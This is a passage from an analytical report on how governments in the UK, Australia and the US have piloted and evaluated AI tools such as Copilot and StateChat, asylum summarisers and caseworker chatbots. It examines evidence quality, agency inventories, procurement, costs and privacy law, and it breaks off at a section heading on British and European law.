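Australia's government ran a similar trial in 2024, with about 5,765 licences in 56 agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) reports that participants, who had volunteered, estimated savings of up to an hour on summarising, writing first drafts and finding information. But only a third used Copilot daily, and up to 7% found it added time to some activities. About 64% of managers thought their teams had become more efficient or produced better work. In an earlier survey, 61% of managers couldn't confidently tell which work came from Copilot, so their impressions of its effect deserve some caution.

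The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) covers 218 staff over 14 weeks. Most used Copilot two or three times a week or less, some because it had disappointed them early on, and the evaluators found no clear evidence of better work. They calculated that a mid-level official would need to move only 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value tasks to cover the cost of the licence. This threshold is very low, and it leaves out training, checking and mistakes, which probably cost more than the licence.

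In the British and Australian pilots, staff with conditions such as ADHD or dyslexia often found Copilot especially helpful, for instance for following meetings or starting a document. These accounts come mainly from interviews and satisfaction scores, but they are consistent enough to be fairly convincing.

The most recent evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (January 2026), tested Copilot as it was from October 2024 to March 2025. No comparable evaluation of the 2026 tools seems to be public yet. DWP improved on the earlier studies by surveying 2,535 people without Copilot as well as 1,716 users. After adjusting for differences such as grade and job, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

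The DWP result supports the 26-minute figure less well than it appears to, for two reasons. First, DWP's headline 19 minutes seems to be the saving on one average task, not on the whole day. DWP also gives a separate saving for each of eight tasks, from 9 minutes a day for meetings to 26 for finding information, and the average of these is 19. Adding up all eight gives 155 minutes a day, which is hard to believe when most users reported saving an hour or less in total. Second, some of the difference between users and non-users probably has nothing to do with Copilot.

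The other problem is that the estimate depends heavily on an adjustment for people's interest in AI. Without it, the estimate was only 10 to 12 minutes. DWP argues that AI enthusiasts spend longer on these tasks anyway, so a simple comparison hides part of their saving. That may be right, but DWP measured interest by asking people to remember how they had felt before the trial, and months of using Copilot could have changed their answers. Adjusting for this one question nearly doubled the estimate, and adjusting for another could change it again.

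DWP also gave Copilot only to head-office staff, not to the jobcentre staff who deal with claimants. The trial is therefore poor evidence about casework, which is most of what the department does.

### StateChat's two hours a week

American agencies publish similar figures. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Gray Barrett, a State Department official, estimated in October 2026 that the department's chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week on average. The Technology Modernization Fund, a government fund that helped pay for the chatbot, gives the same figure in *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* and attributes it to users' own reports.

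The department's published survey dates from August and September 2025. *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (Smith, 2026) reports that staff chose whether to take part and that 2,706 gave usable answers. They reported saving an average of 1.6 hours a week per task, not per person. The department cautioned that statistical inference from the survey is not appropriate, so the results can't be used to estimate savings among the 62,000 people who had used StateChat by June 2026.

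The fund nevertheless projects savings of nearly 2 million hours in 2026, worth $94 million. It also reports that the main uses save 20,000 hours a week, which would be about 1 million a year. Two hours a week for all 62,000 users would be more than 6 million hours a year. The fund doesn't explain why these figures differ.

### What self-reports, volunteers and missing comparison groups do

To report a time saving, a person has to compare how long a task took with her estimate of how long it would have taken without the tool. She may remember the old way as slower than it was, or forget the minutes she spent rewording her request. In Colorado, half of the adjudicators believed the drafting tool saved them time, when the measured saving was four seconds. Self-reports also vary widely between places. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration’s Generative AI Pilot for State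 Workers* gives an average saving of 95 minutes a day for state employees using ChatGPT, nearly four times the British figure. The tools didn't differ by that much, so a large part of the gap probably comes from who took part and how their employers asked about time savings.

Volunteers usually start out keener on a tool and are also more likely to answer questions about it. At DBT, people with randomly assigned licences held about 30% of the licences but returned only 18% of the diaries, so volunteers were about twice as likely to return one. Similarly, the GSA noticed that frequent users of its own staff chatbot were more likely to answer its survey, while the typical user had sent only six prompts in the first five weeks.

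Without a comparison group, an agency also can't separate the tool's effects from those of anything else that happened during the pilot. GDS's trial ended in December, when many people were on leave, and Microsoft kept adding features throughout. Some of these effects would lower the savings. A few staff held back from learning a tool they expected to lose after three months, and others had no time to learn it. Overall, though, the biases in these pilots inflate the results.

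DBT could have avoided most of this at little extra cost. It had already given about 300 licences to randomly chosen staff, so sending the same questions about workload and output to 300 randomly chosen colleagues without a licence would have given it a small randomised trial.

### A chatbot and a form-filling assistant for caseworkers

Pilots with caseworkers are much smaller. Chen and colleagues followed 61 caseworkers at six Los Angeles County organisations for 14 weeks in 2025, in a field pilot of the benefits chatbot that inspired the randomised experiment. The pilot had a comparison group, but the researchers didn't assign people to it at random.

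About 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week, and use declined over time. The researchers tested whether the chatbot reduced the effort and stress of learning the rules, but the results were inconclusive because the groups were small and too few people answered the final survey. The published summary doesn't include an error rate for answers in the field or a measured time saving.

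Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives several reasons for the low use. Some caseworkers checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the chatbot existed. Others already knew the answer or preferred the official website. Some worried about outdated rules and wanted to see when each answer was last updated. The chatbot also couldn't list nearby shelters or hotlines, which a caseworker with a homeless client may need more than an explanation of federal tax credits. Use was higher at sites where many clients pass through quickly, and where managers kept reminding staff about the tool. A chatbot that greatly improves answers in an experiment, where everyone sees its suggestions, can therefore make little difference in an office where people rarely open it.

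Nava's form-filling agent does more of the work itself. It searches an organisation's databases for a client's details and enters them in a benefits application while the caseworker talks to the client. According to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery*, about a dozen staff at a county children's agency in Riverside, California, are trying it. The agent first scans the form and lists what is missing, such as a medical record, so that the client can start looking for it. It then marks each field it has filled and explains where the information came from. The caseworker corrects and approves the form before it is submitted.

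These are good design choices, because a marked field with a source is quick to check. But the evidence so far consists of favourable comments from staff and Nava, with no error rates or measured times. The most worrying error would be a plausible one, such as last year's wage copied from an old record. A caseworker in the middle of a conversation could easily approve it, and the client would then have reported the wrong income.

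### Child welfare notes

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) did measure errors. The researchers worked with a Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to know why some families stayed under its supervision for so long. Each family has a service plan with goals, such as a father learning to control his anger, and caseworkers write a note after every visit, call or email. The researchers wanted to find out whether a model could identify which notes showed work towards a goal.

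The researchers used a version of Llama 3.1 small enough to run on their own machines, since the notes were too sensitive to send elsewhere. For each note, the model wrote a summary and then answered yes or no. One researcher read all 6,031 notes from 100 cases to check the answers, and asked two colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones.

The model missed 13–15% of the notes that showed relevant work. It was much worse at recognising notes that showed none. It wrongly answered yes to 27% of these in the shortest cases, 47% in cases lasting about eight months to a year, and 38% in the longest cases, which the agency most wanted to understand. A supervisor who relied on the model could therefore think that a stalled case was progressing.

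Some of the mistakes came from a weak model and a crude set-up. If a goal mentioned "support", the model tended to accept any note about support. It didn't recognise hospital abbreviations, and it couldn't tell which parent a note was about because the researchers had removed the names. A current model would probably do much better on all of these.

Other cases were hard for people too. One plan called for the agency to refer two separated parents to a mediator, but the parents quarrelled so much that the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them herself. The researchers' colleagues at the agency saw reasons both for and against counting this as work on the goal. In the longest cases, new crises often made the plan out of date, so even a perfect reader would have been tracking the wrong goals. The study tested the labels without having staff use them, so it did not measure any effect on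 staff time.

None of these pilots tested AI note-taking on social workers' visits, an obvious use given how many notes they write. Nava has built a tool that summarises calls with clients, but in December 2025 it was still a proof of concept. The nearest evidence comes from office meetings. DBT's users reported saving about 40 minutes per meeting after correction, while meetings showed the smallest saving of the eight tasks in DWP's comparison. Neither result transfers well to a home visit, because a colleague who was at an office meeting will probably object if the minutes are wrong, whereas a family may never see the note about them and a court may rely on it a year later.

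### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in the UK, piloted two tools in 2024. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to more than 50 pages. The other searches the department's official notes on conditions in each country and summarises what it finds. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared decision-makers who had the tools with others who didn't, and asked both groups to log their time on each case.

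| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Decision-makers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged, with and without | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |

These comparisons are better than asking people to guess how much time they saved, but the Home Office chose offices that were available, and staff timed themselves. The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without each tool.

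That result is less reassuring for the summaries, because technical specialists read every summary before any decision-maker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Decision-makers therefore never saw the tool's known failures, and the 23 minutes don't include the specialists' time. Even then, 23% of users who answered the survey weren't fully confident in the summaries, although that was only about six people. The designers had also left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, so a decision-maker who doubted a sentence had to search for the passage it was based on.

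In *Asylum*, Norris (2025) told Parliament in November 2025 that all asylum decision-makers now had the search tool. The summary tool was due to follow in the new year. In a later answer, also titled *Asylum*, the Home Office repeated the 9% figure and said that the summaries were not yet in operational use.

### When a draft saves time overall

The asylum figures can illustrate how a saving depends on checking. Suppose an office uses the model's draft summaries without the specialists. Over 100 cases, it saves 2,300 minutes, or about 38 hours, and nine of the summaries contain an error. The other numbers in this example are invented. A quick check takes 10 minutes per case and catches six of the nine errors, while a thorough check takes 20 minutes and catches eight. Each missed error creates extra work for the office later, such as a second interview or an appeal.

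| Staff hours gained or lost per 100 cases | No check | Quick check | Thorough check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed error costs 2 hours | +20 | +16 | +3 |
| A missed error costs 5 hours | −7 | +7 | 0 |
| A missed error costs 10 hours | −52 | −8 | −5 |

With a quick check, the office breaks even if a missed error leads to about seven hours of extra work on average. Checking wastes time if errors lead to little extra work, but if they lead to a lot, the office needs the thorough check, which uses up nearly all of the time saved. Many errors would lead to none. For example, a wrong date for a bus journey may never affect the decision. But the Home Office doesn't report how serious the errors in its 9% were, so the real average could fall in any row.

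The table also covers only the office's time. If the office wrongly refuses an applicant, she may have to return to a country where she is in danger, and hours saved on other cases don't make up for that.

Better models would improve the figures a lot, and faster checks would also help. If only two summaries in 100 contained an error, the office would save about 18 hours per 100 cases without any checks, even at 10 hours per error. If references to the transcript cut the thorough check from 20 minutes to eight, the office would save about 15 hours per 100 cases with the 2024 model, again at 10 hours per error and with only one error missed.

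## What agencies report using, and what they say holds them back

Few of the AI tools in government offices have a published evaluation, even one as limited as the Home Office's. For the rest, the main evidence is what agencies report about themselves. The American and British governments both publish lists of their tools. These lists are useful for finding out which tools exist, but they contain almost nothing about how well the tools work.

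### The American inventory

US federal agencies have to list the ways they use AI every year. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, published the combined list for 2025 in April 2026, with 3,611 entries. An entry might be a chatbot for staff, a program that spots unusual activity on a computer network, or one that guides a small satellite, so the total isn't a count of language models.

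The federal list of AI use cases grew by 105% from 2024 to 2025 according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), but by 69% according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The two figures start from different 2024 totals. The first version of the 2024 list had 1,757 entries, but several agencies missed the deadline, and FedScoop reports that an updated version had 2,133. The 69% figure uses the updated total, which is the better baseline.

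Even 69% overstates the growth. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the jump came from a change in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research projects (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the increase is about 51%, and some of that probably also comes from better reporting.

Most of the entries aren't in ordinary use. The definitions in the table come from OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025).

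| Stage | Meaning | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | The agency is still developing or buying the tool | 41% |
| Pilot | The agency is running a limited test | 19% |
| Deployed | The agency has authorised the tool or is using it | 31% |
| Retired | The agency listed the tool last year but has since dropped it | 9% |

The shares are estimates that combine three published figures. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 entries as deployed or in pilot, Brookings puts nearly 60% in pilot or pre-deployment, and FedScoop puts roughly 9% as retired. On these figures, about 1,100 uses are in operation. Staff may rely on fewer, because OMB's definition seems to include tools that agencies have authorised but nobody uses.

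Science was the most common category in 2025, largely because of NASA. Administrative work came next, followed by IT, law enforcement and health, although agencies left the category blank for many entries. Common tasks included finding, summarising and editing text, analysing data, making predictions and running chatbots. At the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, 17 entries (about half) help serve the public and process benefits. Across government, 102 entries use some version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 use Anthropic's Claude.

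### What the inventory leaves out

The total is a poor measure of how much staff use language models. OMB lists 20 everyday uses, such as writing first drafts, summarising long reports, transcribing meetings and sorting email, and an agency can report each of them once for the whole organisation. An agency where 50,000 people draft letters with a chatbot could therefore report that as a single entry, the same as an experiment with three users. An OMB official told a conference that in 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. That figure is probably a better sign of how widely the tools have spread, although it measures access rather than use.

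Other uses are missing from the inventory. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to report, and most basic research is exempt. Brookings notes that the lists also omit AI used by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Because the inventory is federal, it doesn't cover the state offices that decide unemployment claims like Vigil's.

Agencies also disagree about what counts as a use. Some listed the ordinary statistics programs R and Stata as separate entries, sometimes more than once, while others left them out.

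Agencies classify risk just as unevenly. OMB requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is the principal basis for an important decision or action. Agencies gave this label to 445 entries, 12% of the total. The Biden administration's test was broader and included systems that "significantly influence" an outcome. Brookings found that under the new test, the immigration enforcement agency marked uses as not high-impact if their output wasn't the principal basis for a decision, while the border agency labeled similar uses high-impact. Two Justice Department offices gave opposite labels to what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend.

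For another 110 entries, agencies presumed that the use was high-impact and then decided that it wasn't. A summarising tool like the one that could have missed page nine in Vigil's case might not count as high-impact, because an official still decides each case.

When Brookings analysed the list, the entries for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information on safeguards. Some agencies may have had the safeguards but not described them. Several agencies added detail around a compliance deadline in April 2026, and others removed the high-impact label at about the same time.

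The biggest gap is in OMB's form, which requires agencies to describe the benefits they expect from a tool but has no field for the actual benefits, the error rate, the number of users or the cost. For high-impact uses, agencies report whether they tested the tool before deployment but not the results.

### The British register

Britain's register is much smaller because it covers fewer kinds of tool. The minister Murray (2026) told Parliament in *Government Departments* that departments must publish a record for algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. A department that gives staff Copilot for drafting emails would not normally need one.

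The UK's algorithmic transparency register had 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). By spring 2026 it had 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an outside copy of the register, has 136 records from 73 public bodies. The science and benefits departments have published the most. The growth is mostly from departments catching up with a standard that became mandatory in 2024, so it is poor evidence of how quickly they are adopting AI.

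The government met its goal of publishing a record for every in-scope tool by the end of 2025. But the goal covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and it excluded the many public bodies attached to departments.

### How many staff use AI

Surveys can measure how much time staff think AI saves them, which lists of tools can't. The largest is the UK's 2025 Civil Service People Survey, which drew 343,961 responses in September and October 2025 and included questions about AI for the first time. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports that 27% of respondents said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The share was 57% at the science department, which promotes AI across government, but only 22% at the tax and benefits departments, which handle far more cases, and 6.5% at the Scottish courts service.

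The survey doesn't show what causes these differences. Staff who handle claims may have found the tools less useful, or they may not have had them, since the benefits department's Copilot trial covered only its head office. The question also groups people who save 40 minutes a week with people who have never used AI. Still, participants in the government's big Copilot pilot reported saving more than two hours a week on average, so the survey result is another sign that the pilot's participants weren't typical civil servants.

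Earlier surveys asked organisations rather than their staff. In 2024 the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported in *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI* that AI was not yet widely used, although 70% of the bodies it surveyed were piloting or planning it. The 70% figure is a useful baseline but isn't comparable with a share of individual staff.

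About 80% of staff at the US agency that runs Medicare use AI, according to FedScoop's *Top CMS tech official says agency is shifting focus from AI usage* (2026). The agency's technology chief, Patrick Newbold, was pleased with the figure but questioned whether it mattered. His doubt is reasonable, because casework could get better, get worse or stay the same when most staff use AI.

### Agents, announced and measured

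In the 2024 inventory, agencies described only a handful of uses across the federal government as agents. The 2025 list from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) alone has several, though FedScoop notes that they are still a small part of it. One is a pilot of OpenAI's Deep Research at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has announced agents for all its employees, according to FedManager's *HHS Launches Sweeping AI Strategy as FDA Rolls Out Agentic AI Tools*. These statements describe access to agents and include no results.

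The IRS pilot, which the agency described in November 2026, is closer to casework. The IRS already uses machine-learning models to flag unusual tax returns and compare them with other data. The pilot's agent starts later, once the taxpayer has replied, and prepares the case for an employee to decide. Jim Clifford, the official responsible, told Bracken that people would always make the judgements. He gave no timetable or results.

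Clifford also said the IRS is 99% accurate at stopping identity-theft refund fraud, but that figure describes the existing fraud-detection system. To judge the agent, the IRS would need to know how often the agent overlooks a document that clears an honest taxpayer, and whether honest taxpayers get their refunds sooner.

In June 2026, HHS asked suppliers for fixed-price pilots that would each give up to 1,000 "power users", with an option for 10,000, unlimited access to advanced models and agents. Nextgov's *HHS issues call for AI to support its ‘power users’* (2026) reports that the department wanted to see which tasks people used the tools for, which features it could turn on immediately and which needed more security or privacy work. HHS planned to run several suppliers' pilots in parallel and compare them before signing a larger contract, according to Washington Technology's *HHS to pit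 AI vendors against each other in parallel pilots* (2026).

This is a better way to choose a product than reading suppliers' brochures. But power users are even less typical than the volunteers in the Copilot pilots. The plan also concentrates on how much people use the tools and for what, so HHS could finish with excellent usage data and still not know whether the tools had improved anyone's work. In November, the department was also testing AI on Freedom of Information Act requests for government records, with the stated aim of a more efficient and responsive service, according to *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website* (Robles, 2026).

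Some states report finished systems. Kansas replaced unemployment software from the 1970s with a new platform in 29 months. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that the old system worked only 65% of the time and the new one has had no downtime. Training a new employee takes two weeks instead of eight. Software now transcribes calls and decides some claims automatically, while staff handle the cases that need judgement. The same source also lists permits and court cases among states' uses of AI.

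These are real improvements if the figures are right, but the article relies on the state's labour secretary and an executive from Amazon's cloud business, who both have an interest in the project looking successful. Kansas also changed everything at once, and a new system without AI would probably have cut the downtime and much of the training. None of the published figures measures whether the automatic decisions are correct.

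### Skills and pay

An agency without technical staff can buy a tool, but it will struggle to judge whether the tool works and may have to rely on the supplier's word. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) describes an imbalance between the government's digital leaders and suppliers, which are often large American companies. It adds that the people who decide on funding and scope are usually not specialists.

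The British government plans to raise digital staff from 5% of the civil service to 10% by 2030. A letter of 11 May 2026, in the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), lists 2,000 apprenticeships and a special pay framework, which 36 organisations have adopted. The science department (DSIT) recorded the committee's recommendation on the skills gap as complete because it had sent this update, which may have met the recommendation's wording, although the shortage remains. The committee's chair wrote in June to ask about progress, and Mian (2026), the department's top official, replied in July by describing its reform programme.

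Brookings found that fewer than 3% of about 56,000 US federal advertisements for technical jobs since 2016 mentioned AI skills. Pay is part of the problem, since the normal scale tops out at just under $190,000, far less than a leading AI company would offer. But the current and former staff Brookings interviewed complained more about the lack of promotion. A specialist who reaches the top technical grade often has to move to another agency or leave, so higher starting salaries alone might not keep people for long.

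The government also caused some of the shortage. Many AI specialists joined in a 2024 hiring drive and were still on probation when the Trump administration cut the workforce in 2025, which made them easier to dismiss. Officials who name "skills" as a barrier may be describing the effects of those cuts.

### Buying from suppliers

American agencies usually approve software after a one-time security assessment, and a major change can trigger another. This works well enough for a database that changes every few years. But an AI supplier may replace its model several times before an agency finishes the paperwork, so staff must either use an old model or wait for another assessment. A law meant to limit government forms can also require six to nine months of approvals before an agency can ask the public what they think of a tool.

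Brookings drew these complaints partly from responses to a White House request for ideas on regulatory reform. People who answer such a request are likely to want fewer rules. The delays seem real, but the assessments also protect claimants' records, a benefit that a list of complaints doesn't measure.

Agencies rely heavily on contractors. The 2025 inventory has information on who built the tool for fewer than half of the uses it lists. Among these, contractors helped build 72% of the deployed tools, compared with about half of those not yet deployed. Agencies may be starting to build more themselves, or they may be able to make a prototype but not run it at full scale.

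An agency becomes more dependent on a supplier once staff have built their routines around its product. HHS had planned in June to compare suppliers before making a large commitment. In October it announced that it intended to give Anthropic a contract without competition, so that staff could keep using Claude after a $1 promotional deal ended (Bruce, 2026, *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*). The decision may be sensible, because replacing a tool that staff use every day would be disruptive. But the supplier knows this too, which weakens the department's position in price negotiations.

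Agencies can also lose a supplier for political reasons. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software after the company refused to let the Pentagon use it for surveillance and autonomous weapons. In October the General Services Administration signed a new discount deal with Anthropic for the whole federal government. An office that had built its casework around Anthropic's Claude could have lost the tool and regained it within the year, for reasons unrelated to how well it handled cases.

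In Britain, a purchasing scheme for AI offers 598 suppliers, about 85% of them small or medium-sized. Many of the small suppliers probably build on models from the same few large companies, so there may be less competition than the number of suppliers suggests. In its *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026), the Public Accounts Committee expressed concern that officials had marked several recommendations on technology suppliers as closed without fully carrying them out.

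### Running costs

Many American agencies adopted chatbots when they cost almost nothing. Under the GSA's OneGov programme, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were available for $1 or less. In August 2026, a GSA official told FedScoop that prices would "eventually increase". Since October, agencies have paid for ChatGPT by use, at a 50% discount that lasts 27 months, according to the GSA. Claude is now also priced by use, at a 40% discount. Google extended its offer in November, after a year at 47 cents per agency (Will (2026), *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). USAi, the government's shared AI platform, began charging agencies in September (Will (2026), *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

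Suppliers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word, so the bill depends on how much text a model reads and writes. Agents read a lot. At a hypothetical price of $3 per million tokens, a short question and answer might use 2,000 tokens and cost less than a cent. An agent that rereads a 30,000-token case file at each of 20 steps uses 600,000 tokens and costs $1.80. That comes to $180,000 for 100,000 cases a year, or $360,000 if the cases turn out to need 40 steps each.

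At $1.80, the agent is still far cheaper than half an hour of an official's time. Predicting the total bill is the harder problem. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) quotes an analyst's warning that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. Federal agencies start preparing their budgets about a year and a half before the financial year begins, when they can hardly know which models they will use, let alone how many steps an agent will take. An agency could set a spending limit, but its agents might reach it and stop working in the last month of the year.

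The GSA says its AI deals have saved $1.4 billion. It presumably calculated this by comparing the promotional prices with normal ones, in which case agencies would never have spent much of that money.

### Time for testing, and weak evaluation

The people best able to test a tool usually have a backlog of cases. In the Los Angeles test of 770 questions about food benefits, at least two auditors confirmed each answer. If each check took five minutes, the checks alone would have taken about 128 hours, or more than three working weeks, before anyone tested a model. Much of this work can be reused, but someone has to revise the answers whenever the rules change, and experts have to review the model's free-text answers again each time the supplier updates it.

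Staff cuts make this harder. The US health research agency, the NIH, lost more than 4,000 employees in about a year while its AI uses rose from 82 to 124, according to Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026). Will reported that an Agriculture Department official has already called routine human review "untenable" because of cuts. Sharing the work across agencies would help. The GSA intends to handle buying and testing for agencies that pay for USAi, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). A central team can check a model's security and general accuracy once for everyone, but not whether it applies one agency's benefit rules correctly.

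Evaluation is easy to drop when time is short because nobody outside the office notices. But unless a team records how long cases take before a pilot and sets a target, it can't measure the time saved or tell whether the pilot fell short. Managers then have little to go on except staff opinion, which in Colorado was far more favourable than the measurements.

The National Audit Office's guide warns, in line with the Copilot pilots, that scattered time savings don't readily add up to large ones for the whole organisation, and it finds that large financial savings from AI haven't yet appeared in government or business. It also calls it a "major flaw" to judge experiments by the same value-for-money tests as established technology. These points are in some tension. A small experiment can be worth its cost even if the office learns only that an idea doesn't work, but a department that wants to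 give the tool to 20,000 people should have better evidence of value for money.

### Pilots that never scale

A pilot avoids most of these barriers because it can run on a promotional licence, with keen volunteers, a few hundred tidy cases and a specialist who fixes problems by hand. Full operation needs a permanent budget, a contract, training, support and connections to old case systems. Each of these may depend on a different part of the organisation, and any one of those parts can stop the project. The pilot team often has no authority over them.

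The US inventory can't show how often this happens. The high share of pilots and unfinished tools could mean that projects get stuck, or that agencies keep starting new ones. To tell the difference, researchers would have to follow each project from year to year, but several agencies don't give their entries permanent ID numbers. Brookings matched entries by name and could link only a little over 1,000 between 2024 and 2025.

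Stopping a pilot can also be the right decision. The audit office's guide tells departments to expect failures and share what they learn, and to decide in advance what evidence would make them stop, redesign or expand a pilot. It also warns of pilots that gradually come into everyday use without proper controls. This may be more dangerous than stopping, because staff come to depend on a tool that nobody formally approved.

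Central government is supposed to remove the obstacles that departments share, but it is behind schedule. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), dated 18 May, DSIT moved its deadline for improving how government buys AI from January to September 2026. It also moved the deadlines for two recommendations on old systems from January to the autumn, and for two on digital leadership from June to December. DSIT attributes the delays to reorganisation and the time needed to find staff, and says the new dates will keep the work "robust" and "feasible".

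These explanations are believable, but the letter describes reorganisations and staffing almost as outside events, when ministers and senior officials decide on both. Officials' complaints about a "risk-averse culture" need similar care. The technologists Brookings interviewed wanted room to experiment, and some caution in government is surely just habit. But a manager who refuses to let an untested tool recommend benefit denials looks equally risk-averse to the team that built it, and without a proper test neither side can show that the other is wrong.

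## Moving case data to a language model

Some of the caution has a legal basis. When a caseworker pastes part of a claim into a chatbot, she sends a copy of someone's records to another computer, often one owned by an outside company. The claimant had little choice but to give those details to get a benefit. American, British and European laws therefore limit who may receive the copy and what they may do with it.

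### The path of one claim

Suppose Colorado had drafted the questions about Vigil's forklift with a supplier's hosted model instead of one it ran itself. The drafting software copies the relevant parts of her claim from the department's case system and adds the adjudicator's instruction to make a prompt, which is the text the model receives. The model needs her reason for leaving, the warehouse's reply and some dates, but not her Social Security number or bank details. The simplest way to protect those is to leave them out of the prompt.

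Hiding her identity would be harder. Few forklift drivers in Pueblo quit a cold-storage warehouse on 6 March, so anyone who knows her could recognise her story without her name. Removing names can also make a model less accurate, as it did in the Canadian child welfare study.

The software encrypts the prompt in transit, but the computer running the model normally has to decrypt it to process it. Answering a prompt doesn't change the model, so another customer can't extract Vigil's story by asking the model about her. The risk is greater if someone later trains a model on the prompts, because models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Colorado trained its drafting model on real claims, so it has good reason to guard the model's files as carefully as the claims.

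| Stage | Who holds the data | Who could see it | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case system | The state department, often with a contractor | Adjudicators, supervisors, system administrators | A federal regulation requires states to keep unemployment records confidential |
| Prompt | The department's drafting software | The adjudicator and the people who maintain the software | The same duty of confidentiality |
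| Computer that runs the model | The supplier, or a cloud company it rents from | Usually nobody, but some engineers may be able to get access | The supplier's contract, which has to carry the state's safeguards |
| Output | The department | The adjudicator, and both parties if the text enters the decision | State rules on case files and appeals |
| Logs and backups | The department and the supplier | Security staff, auditors, sometimes a court | Contract terms on deletion, and the state's rules on keeping records |

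Suppliers often keep prompts and answers for a time to detect abuse, and an agency needs its own log to reconstruct what output an adjudicator received from a model. A supplier may also be unable to keep a promise to delete data. In 2025 a court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, although some business customers were exempt. An agency therefore has to ask a supplier what it stores, for how long, and whether the same deletion deadline applies to backups.

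### American privacy law

The Privacy Act of 1974 governs records that a federal agency looks up by a person's name or number. It protects citizens and permanent residents, so it doesn't cover many asylum applicants. It generally doesn't bind state agencies, so Colorado's department mainly has to follow the federal unemployment regulation and state law.

Under the Act, an agency may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose set by statute or presidential order. It can't disclose a record without the person's written consent unless one of a dozen exceptions applies. One exception covers the agency's own staff who need the record for their duties. Another covers a "routine use", which the Act defines as a use of a record "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected". The agency has to publish each routine use in advance and allow 30 days for comment.

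A federal agency that sends claims to a hosted model would probably rely on a published routine use for contractors. The Act also extends its duties to a company that operates a records system for the agency. It is less clear whether a supplier that processes a prompt for a few seconds operates such a system, so the agency should write those duties into the contract.

Congress added rules on computer matching in 1988. They apply when, for example, an agency compares its benefit rolls with another agency's payroll to check eligibility or recover money. The agencies need a written agreement that sets out the purpose, the legal authority, the expected savings and when they will destroy the data. Before cutting anyone's benefit, the agency must generally verify the result independently and give the person notice and a chance to contest it. This protection matters because even a low error rate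 affects many people at scale. If a match wrongly flags one person in a thousand, a check of two million claimants wrongly flags 2,000.

The drafters expected agencies to compare one large file with another. A language model agent might instead open a single claimant's record at a second agency, read it and move on to the next claim. After a year it would have compared records for as many people as a traditional match, but the agency using it could argue that no match had ever been run. It seems much safer to treat such an agent as a matching programme from the start.

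Tax data has stricter protection. Section 6103 of the tax code makes returns and related information confidential unless a specific exception allows disclosure. Some exceptions let benefit agencies check income, but the agency that receives the data must protect it to IRS standards. If Vigil's file contained income data from the IRS, the department would still have to meet those standards when copying the data into a prompt.

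### Security approval for cloud services

Federal agencies also need security approval for the cloud services they use. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), an assessor tests a service against a federal catalogue of security controls. The number of controls depends on whether a breach would cause low, moderate or high harm. Agencies can reuse an existing assessment, but each must authorise its own use of the service. In March 2025 the GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. The GSA later gave AI assistants priority.

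FedRAMP approval covers how well a supplier protects data. It doesn't give an agency legal authority to send that data, so a caseworker could still violate section 6103 by entering tax return information into an approved chatbot. The approval process also doesn't test whether the model's answers are right.

### British and European law

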